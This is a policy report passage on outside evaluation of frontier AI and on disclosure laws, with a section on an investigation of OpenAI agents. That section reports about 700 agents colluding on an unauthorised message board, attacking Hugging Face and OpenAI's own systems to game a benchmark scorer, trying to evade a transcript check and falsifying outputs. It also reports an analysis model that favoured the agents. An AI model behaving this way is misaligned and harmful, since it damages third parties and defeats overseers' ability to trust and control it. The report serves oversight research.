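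Tests can still be unreliable when researchers have more access. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to use test results to learn much about behaviour outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said the problem gets worse when researchers test several agents together, because more things can affect the outcome.

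### Who sets the terms

The amount of access a developer gives outsiders does not determine how freely they can publish. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning for its Frontier Risk Report. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for this kind of work, although companies give it free use of their models.

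| Arrangement | Who decides on access | Who pays | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through the public interface | Anyone with an account, within the terms of service | The tester | No review, but the developer can close the account |
| US and UK government testing | The developer, by voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | The four developers | METR, with free model use | Approves non-public evidence, not conclusions |
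| Investigation of the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | METR, with free model use | Can redact non-public information |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, who work inside the company | OpenAI | Varies; METR takes no payment | Can redact confidential information |
| Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty | Anthropic | Anthropic | Claims a right to approve reports by firms new to it |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The law requires an audit; the developer hires the auditor | The developer | Must publish summaries of the audits |
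| Vetted researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act | A national regulator | The researchers | None over the findings |

Voluntary arrangements belong to the collaborative channel, because outsiders contribute findings. Members of the public can also try to get government test results through the on-request channel. Summaries of Illinois audits fall under mandatory public disclosure. The Digital Services Act creates a legal right to request information from private companies, but only for approved researchers, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these channels.

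### Does any law give researchers a right of access?

No American frontier AI law lets a researcher demand access to a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how much third parties were involved in their risk assessments, but it does not require them to involve any.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree, with some exceptions, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This includes access to the model's reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. But signing is voluntary, the developer writes the criteria for selecting evaluators, and the Code gives rejected applicants no right to challenge the decision.

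#### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers can get non-public data from the largest of them, which are those that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers have been able to use this procedure since 29 October 2025:

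1. The researcher applies to the national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, in the country where the platform has its EU base. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The coordinator checks that the research concerns systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children, or the platform's efforts to reduce them. It also checks that the researcher needs the data.
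3. If the application passes, the coordinator sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create serious risks to security or to confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
5. The coordinator decides within another 15 days.

The platform doesn't choose the researcher or the question, which makes this a much stronger right than anything in the Code of Practice.

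Some AI services, such as the AI-written answers in Google Search and the Grok chatbot on X, are already covered because they are part of a designated platform or search engine. The Commission began investigating Grok under the Act in January 2026. ChatGPT is a separate service, and in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, far above the threshold. A designated service's duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company.

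Even a designation would give researchers only part of what they need to study catastrophic risk. Article 40 covers data about the risks of a service in the EU, so a researcher studying how Grok's images spread on X could ask for data about views and complaints. Researchers would have trouble using it to find out whether an unreleased model could help make a pathogen, because that model isn't yet part of such a service.

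### Government testing

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI's web page announcing the other three agreements later went missing, but press coverage of them survives. The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI can't insist on seeing a particular model.

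The government doesn't necessarily report the results to the public itself. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had found security problems in the two companies' systems, but referred readers to the companies' blogs for details of the fixes.

The UK institute has published more. In November 2024 it and CAISI's predecessor released a joint evaluation of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and found they could get past its built-in safeguards in most cases. A company would have had little reason to publicise that result. Government testers also don't depend on developers for income, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons that private groups lack. But the institute isn't a regulator and can't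 stop a release.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate the behaviour of its own agents, nine days after it concluded that the agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research and was on contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

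OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, the last at OpenAI's request: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed.

#### Six days at OpenAI

| Visit | Reason | Agent transcripts available |
|---|---|---|
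| 29–31 July | The investigation as first planned | About 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion |
| 5–6 August | Questions about the data, and more experiments | The same set |
| 15–16 August | Gaps that the investigators had pointed out | Another 1,196, overlapping with the first set |

The investigators obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. If the investigators had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have had less than a quarter of the transcripts.

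They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. They couldn't question the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis.

#### What they found

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores agents on exploiting known software flaws. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

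The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had figured out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented.

About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Agents deliberately falsified outputs in at least 96 transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small experiments. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

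#### How reliable the findings are

The investigators couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to favour the agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a misleading description. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too serious. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them.

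They checked the coverage of their data more directly by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that their data covered slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 pieces of raw reasoning in their private report. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it trained and used the main model. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out.

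They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of their decisions. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this influence, but readers should bear it in mind when judging how critical the report is.

#### What they couldn't investigate

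The agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions that matter for preventing another breach:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well the safeguards worked, and how far the agents got into the systems they attacked
- whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned the right fixes

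Some relevant events also fell outside the dates. OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day. It described the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The outside investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand and weren't asked to check it, so their report shouldn't be taken as confirming everything OpenAI wrote.

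In July, METR had proposed a much broader kind of inquiry. The Decoder reports that such an inquiry would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. The August investigation covered much of the proposal's first part, on what the agents did and why, but did not search for root causes.

### Embedded evaluators

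Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. At Anthropic, they would be able to watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

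The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people as saying that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

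Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it was seeking only redactions of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

#### Anthropic and Faculty

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators that are new to it. Faculty seems to be one of these, unless Anthropic counts its earlier dealings with Accenture.

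Anthropic's business ties with Accenture are a problem. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic is paying for the evaluation. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs. METR is investigating the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

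#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
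| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get source code, training data, model checkpoints and records from monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Most outside testers have had much less access.

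Outside assessors still don't have the access an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If Apollo is approached by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that there are no standards yet for this kind of work.

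Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement contains the same terms.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding makes it look bad, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo about an incident that OpenAI never reported, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but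 not what the engineer said.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Zvi also criticizes the four projects because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This seems more important than the missing Slack access. The assessors might discover that a model is dangerous, but their job doesn't include checking whether OpenAI broke a promise about how to handle it.

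### Testing without the developer's permission

Many researchers test public models without an agreement with the developer. Terms of service often prohibit attempts to defeat safeguards, so a company can suspend a researcher's account or threaten to sue. It is also unclear how American anti-hacking and copyright law apply to this testing.

Software security has developed reporting channels, legal protections and rewards for people who find flaws. Speakers at a 2024 workshop, described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), wanted similar protections for AI. One speaker, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, had worked on attacks that made models reveal personal information from their training data. A finding like that should go to the developer privately first, since publishing it immediately could expose the people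 concerned.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose a system for reporting flaws in AI models. Researchers would file standardised flaw reports, and developers would run broad disclosure programmes that protect people who test in good faith. A shared body would pass each report to every company that might have the same problem, because a flaw in one model often turns up in others.

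Legal protection of this kind is called a safe harbour. It protects the person who finds the flaw, unlike the safe harbours for companies that report their own incidents. Researchers also need a technical safe harbour, which is a promise that the company won't close their accounts because of their testing.

A criminal could claim to be doing research, so the EU Code of Practice attaches conditions to its protection for evaluators. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who don't misuse people's confidential data, endanger the public, deliberately disrupt the service or use their findings as threats. Evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. The promise covers the independent evaluators to whom the Code's access rules apply, so it may not help a hobbyist who finds a flaw by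 accident.

### Audits required by law

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. They must also publish summaries of the audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These requirements address the gap that Zvi identified in OpenAI's embedded assessments, at least for commitments in the company's statutory framework. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be rehired the next year. A company with a vague framework will also find it easy to pass.

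Frontier AI auditing is very new. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. MINT Research explains that AVERI has defined four levels of assurance and argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information. Developers also must not learn the test questions, since they could train a model to answer them. Google DeepMind has taken part in a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

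California legislators have proposed two other ways to organise outside checks. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would give companies a reason to submit to scrutiny, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require auditors to register with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

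Neither bill would give independent researchers a right of access. In September 2026 Governor Newsom was still asking state agencies how California should use outside evaluators, so the bills don't appear to have settled that question.

### Sharing evidence without publishing everything

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level ladder of disclosure, although disputes about access often sound as if a developer must either publish its evidence or keep it secret. Navaie compares the ladder to how drug companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not the recipe for making the drug. He designed it for research papers, but it also fits the Hugging Face investigation fairly well.

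| Level | What people can see | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Results, and code and data where the law allows | The main findings and the numbers of agents and messages |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, with dangerous or confidential details removed and the reasons recorded | Thirty pieces of raw reasoning, with others paraphrased |
| L2: controlled access | Vetted outsiders see sensitive material under agreed terms | About 1,300 transcripts, which the investigators read at OpenAI |
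| L3: delayed release | The public learns now that the material exists and why it is secret, and sees it later | Would apply if OpenAI set a date or condition for releasing the withheld reasoning |

L2 is particularly useful for safety evidence. A transcript showing how an agent broke into a company could help an attacker, but an investigator can read it and tell the public what the agent was trying to achieve.

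Navaie also proposes that a committee with at least one member independent of the study decide what to withhold. The committee would record who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, and whether redaction would be enough. It would also choose a level on the ladder and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Its members would sign a public log entry, and outsiders could challenge the decision before a second committee with at least half new members. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI made the final decisions about redactions itself.

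The proposal is largely untested. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited independent verification of its main claim, but the sample was small and he coded it alone. The ladder is meant to protect trade secrets as well as dangerous information, but the committee's questions are all about misuse. OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting quotations from its agents' reasoning, and a committee using Navaie's form would have no criteria for deciding whether that was justified.

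## Evidence that disclosure changes conduct

The best-known evidence that disclosure makes organisations behave better comes from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade for hygiene to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent.

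Fung and colleagues treated restaurant grade cards as a model of targeted transparency, and nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted grading since the study appeared. But the finding about hospital admissions has not held up well.

### Did the grades keep people out of hospital?

Jin and Leslie used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. They compared the change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California, to allow for anything that affected the whole state. They used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, because cleaner kitchens shouldn't prevent those. The basic idea is:

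*Effect of grading = (Los Angeles change − California change, foodborne) − (Los Angeles change − California change, other digestive)*

This comparison is valid only if, without the grades, Los Angeles would have followed the same trend as the comparison areas. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader tested that assumption in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they had found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much by chance that even a 20 percent effect would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles looked so different, they extended the records to cover 1983 to 2009.

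The longer record included one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were already falling when grading began. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

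Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in the original model. It allowed foodborne and other digestive admissions to follow different trends in Los Angeles but not elsewhere. When they corrected this and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by the original conclusion for California as a whole. They find a pronounced fall compared with central and northern California, but an insignificant one compared with the rest of Southern California. The southern comparison seems fairer because those counties went through the same outbreak, but it could hide a real effect if the Los Angeles cards also prompted restaurants in neighbouring counties to clean up. In another version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader warn that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. The data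 therefore neither show nor rule out that grading reduced illness.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings about restaurant inspection scores and customers. But higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens, and the Transparency Policy Project cites research that linked disclosure to grade inflation in San Diego. The results of a developer's safety tests can likewise improve while the harm stays the same.

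The Los Angeles study also estimated an effect of roughly 20 percent for both voluntary and mandatory disclosure. These estimates don't establish that the two work equally well, because most large cities in the county quickly made the cards compulsory. The voluntary estimate therefore mainly reflects 1998 and the mandatory one 1999.

Maricopa County, Arizona, adopted voluntary grades for restaurant inspections in 2011. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58 percent of inspections led to a grade being posted online, and that among A-grade restaurants, the better ones were less likely to post their grades than the weaker ones. If AI companies behave similarly, a thin voluntary system card is poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

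### Toxic releases, bank loans and other policies

A 1986 law made American factories report their toxic releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Some large companies promised cuts of up to 90 percent as soon as reporting began, and reported pollution fell substantially over the next decade.

Investors reacted too. James Hamilton (1995) looked for unusual movements in polluters' share prices on the day the first figures came out, and found an average loss of $4.1 million in market value per company. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut emissions more than others in their industries.

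It is harder to say how much disclosure reduced pollution. The register's figures were the first of their kind, so researchers had no baseline. Congress and regulators also used the figures to justify stricter rules, which could have reduced pollution by themselves. Some reported reductions came only from changes in how companies estimated their releases, and the chemicals companies switched to weren't always less toxic. Investors reacted only briefly, and one study found hardly any effect on house prices.

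Fung and colleagues reviewed the research on eight American disclosure policies, including this one, and rated each by whether it had changed behaviour in the direction legislators wanted.

| Rating | Policy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highly effective | Company accounts | Investors use them, and managers watch the share price |
| Highly effective | Los Angeles restaurant grades | Customers see the grade when they choose where to eat |
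| Highly effective | Mortgage lending figures | Advocacy groups and bank regulators use them |
| Moderately effective | Nutrition labels | Many shoppers choose by price and taste |
| Moderately effective | Toxic releases | Regulators use the figures, but few residents do |
| Moderately effective | Workplace chemicals | Workers struggle to understand or act on the data |
| Ineffective | Surgery report cards in New York and Pennsylvania | Patients find the risks hard to weigh |
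| Ineffective | Notice of plant closures | It comes after the company has decided |

The pattern supports the researchers' theory that disclosure works when information fits into decisions people already make. But they judged both how well the information fitted and how well the policy worked, so the pattern isn't an independent test of the theory. Their top rating for restaurants also relied on the hospital finding.

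The mortgage figures are probably the closest parallel to AI safety information, because most borrowers never read them. The advocacy groups that used them had the most influence when a bank wanted to merge and regulators considered its record of lending to local communities. Banks tended to improve that record before they applied. Researchers also linked the disclosures to better access to mortgages for minority borrowers in the 1990s. The effect of disclosure is difficult to separate from that of the merger rules, and disclosure alone might have achieved much less.

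### Records requests and reused data

Freedom of information laws mainly affect officials. In *Sunshine as Disinfectant* (2014), Adriana Cordis and Patrick Warren studied American states that replaced a weak records law with a strong one. Corruption convictions of state and local officials roughly doubled after the change, then declined. Cordis and Warren attribute the rise to better detection and the later decline to officials committing about 20 percent fewer corrupt acts.

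The evidence for that interpretation is indirect, since nobody can count undetected corruption. A state that strengthens its records law may also be cracking down on corruption in other ways. However, convictions of federal officials, whom the state laws didn't cover, showed no similar change. For frontier AI, the comparable benefit would be that officials handle test results and incident reports more carefully because someone might request the file. SB 53 removes much of that pressure by exempting incident reports from records requests.

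Reused data can reach people who would never visit a government website. In an experiment with the city of San Francisco, Weijia Dai and Michael Luca (2020) found that customers responded when the review site Yelp displayed the city's restaurant hygiene scores, and responded more when Yelp added a prominent alert about poor hygiene (*Digitizing Disclosure*). The study is stronger evidence that disclosure changes customers' behavior than that it changes restaurants' hygiene practices.

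Reuse can also show that a disclosure policy is failing. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho points out that detailed inspection records let outsiders test how well food safety programmes work. He found that New York's inspectors varied so much that the grades were unreliable, and that grading had distorted how the city used its enforcement resources.

### Who could make a frontier developer change?

All of these measurements come from other fields. The transparency index measures how much AI companies publish, but a company can publish more without handling its models more carefully. Claims about how customers will respond rest mostly on analogy. Claims about investors, researchers, legislators and regulators also draw on individual cases, mainly from 2026, but there is no comparison that would show what disclosure caused.

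Better measurement will be difficult because there are few large frontier developers and catastrophes are rare. Researchers will probably have even less statistical power than they did with food poisoning.

#### Customers

A diner can understand a restaurant's A or C grade and eat elsewhere, but someone choosing a chatbot would have to interpret a developer's own thresholds for biological weapons. Switching may not help much either when several developers have had similar incidents. Large corporate customers are better able to act on safety information. A bank that gives an agent access to its systems could suffer losses itself, and it can ask for test results before signing a contract. A developer would notice if several such customers left, but this argument is based on incentives and doesn't show that any have done so.

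#### Investors

According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. An opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026), complains that the listing empowers an industry that openly admits it may destroy humanity.

The valuation doesn't prove that investors ignore safety information. They may have already known about the risks, whereas the first toxic release figures surprised them. They may also expect other people to bear most of the harm. Anthropic's managers now have a public share price to watch, and researchers could test whether the price moves when the company publishes an unexpected safety finding.

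#### Researchers

Researchers are the readers most likely to understand a system card, and they can repeat some tests on released models. But even AI companies told NPR that evaluation science can't yet ensure that models always behave as people intend. Researchers can also do little on their own to penalize a developer.

Contracts are a further problem for those who need a developer's cooperation. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's concern that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

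#### Legislators

Legislators can hire staff to explain technical documents and can impose burdens by changing the law. In September 2026, after the disclosures about rogue agents, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on outside checks.

His November recommendations go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

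This is the clearest case of information about frontier AI leading to political action, but it is only one case. Break-ins that made the news probably mattered more than anything developers published under SB 53. The recommendations haven't yet changed any developer's conduct. About three in four Californians said in a spring survey that the government should require testing of advanced models, so voters may add some pressure.

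#### Regulators

Regulators can demand explanations that the public can't, but SB 53's maximum penalty is small for a large developer. If California wins its lawsuit against OpenAI, an order to change the company's testing would probably cost OpenAI more than that penalty.

Banks needed regulators' approval to merge, but a frontier developer doesn't need California's permission to release a model. A poor safety record therefore doesn't automatically delay any of the developer's plans.

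### The three disclosure fallacies

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that laws on training data disclosure tend to fail in three ways. Their main example is AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

The first is a specification gap, in which the law requires information that doesn't serve the law's purpose. AB 2013 makes developers say whether their training data includes personal information, but people can't use that to find out whether a model was trained on theirs. After industry objected, legislators also weakened the requirement from "a description" to "a high-level summary".

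Disclosure laws can require more than anyone checks. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency, and violations probably carry a penalty of at most $2,500 each under general business law. Shen and colleagues point out that nutrition labels, which many people treat as a model for AI, had the same problem. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

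Disclosure leaves an impact gap if companies report accurate information but don't improve. When American food makers had to label sesame as an allergen, more products started listing it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. Consumers may also have no better alternative, since most AI developers train on as much of the internet as they can.

The first documents under AB 2013 fit this criticism. OpenAI and Google published short, general statements. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three documents was specific enough to protect people's data or change how developers train models. They read only a few documents soon after the law took effect and didn't measure whether training practices changed.

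Their argument is about training data, and it only partly applies to safety information.

| Gap | Training data under AB 2013 | Safety information under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A summary can't tell people whether a developer used their data | Developers choose their own tests, but summaries can still inform policy |
| Enforcement | No named agency; probably $2,500 per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
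| Checking a claim | Very hard without the dataset | Possible for some abilities of released models; hard for internal use and safeguards |
| Impact | Customers have few alternatives | The same, but legislators can respond |

The specification gap looks smaller for safety because SB 53 has a different purpose. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe the law's transparency rules as a way to generate evidence. A legislator can learn from a summary that would be useless to someone looking for their own medical records in a dataset. But SB 53 also allows summaries too vague to help either of them.

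The enforcement argument is strongest for claims about what happens inside a company, such as how often staff review a model's changes to its own training code.

#### Transparency washing

The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute uses the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that serves the interests of large technology companies by creating an illusion of substantive change. The term is easy to misuse because almost any company publication could fit it. A fair accusation requires evidence that the company gained credit or avoided regulation while its conduct stayed the same or got worse.

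Anthropic's February 2026 policy change raises suspicion because it combined more disclosure with a weaker promise. But the company was open about the change and about unflattering test results, which doesn't fit that suspicion well.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a more likely candidate, because the president presented the companies' promises as morally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord sets no penalties, names no auditors and doesn't specify what auditors must test. If the companies nevertheless hire independent auditors and fix the problems those auditors find, the accusation will be wrong.

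### Trust but verify

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept that published claims need checking in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they wrote at Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047. They present their principles as a package in which developers would publish information to clear standards, whistleblowers and outside evaluators would get legal protection, and a reporting system would collect reports of harms that appear after release.

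The package addresses the impact gap by not relying on any single kind of reader to do everything. An employee could notice that a published claim is false, an evaluator could confirm it, and a legislator could change the law. A public document lets them all work from the same text. Mortgage lending offers some support for this, since advocacy groups and regulators used the same figures, but AI developers face nothing comparable to the merger approval that banks need.

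Some of the sceptics also support disclosure. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, and Daniel Ho, one of its senior advisers, co-wrote the paper on the three fallacies. Ho also led the re-analysis of the Los Angeles restaurant data. Their work is consistent if disclosure is worth requiring but seldom achieves much without standards and enforcement.

In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue for verification as a response to a dilemma. Policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. Trusting companies produces information quickly, and government checks limit how far companies can abuse that trust. They say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious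 incidents.

The Carnegie report isn't an independent assessment of the California approach, because it shares writers with the California report. Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, also helped write the Carnegie one. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and one of the Carnegie report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of the Carnegie report's writers, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services.

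This case for SB 53 depends more on the law producing evidence for better laws than on it directly changing developers' conduct. By that standard, its first year was disappointing, because the incidents behind Newsom's recommendations became public largely through voluntary company disclosures, outside investigators and the press.
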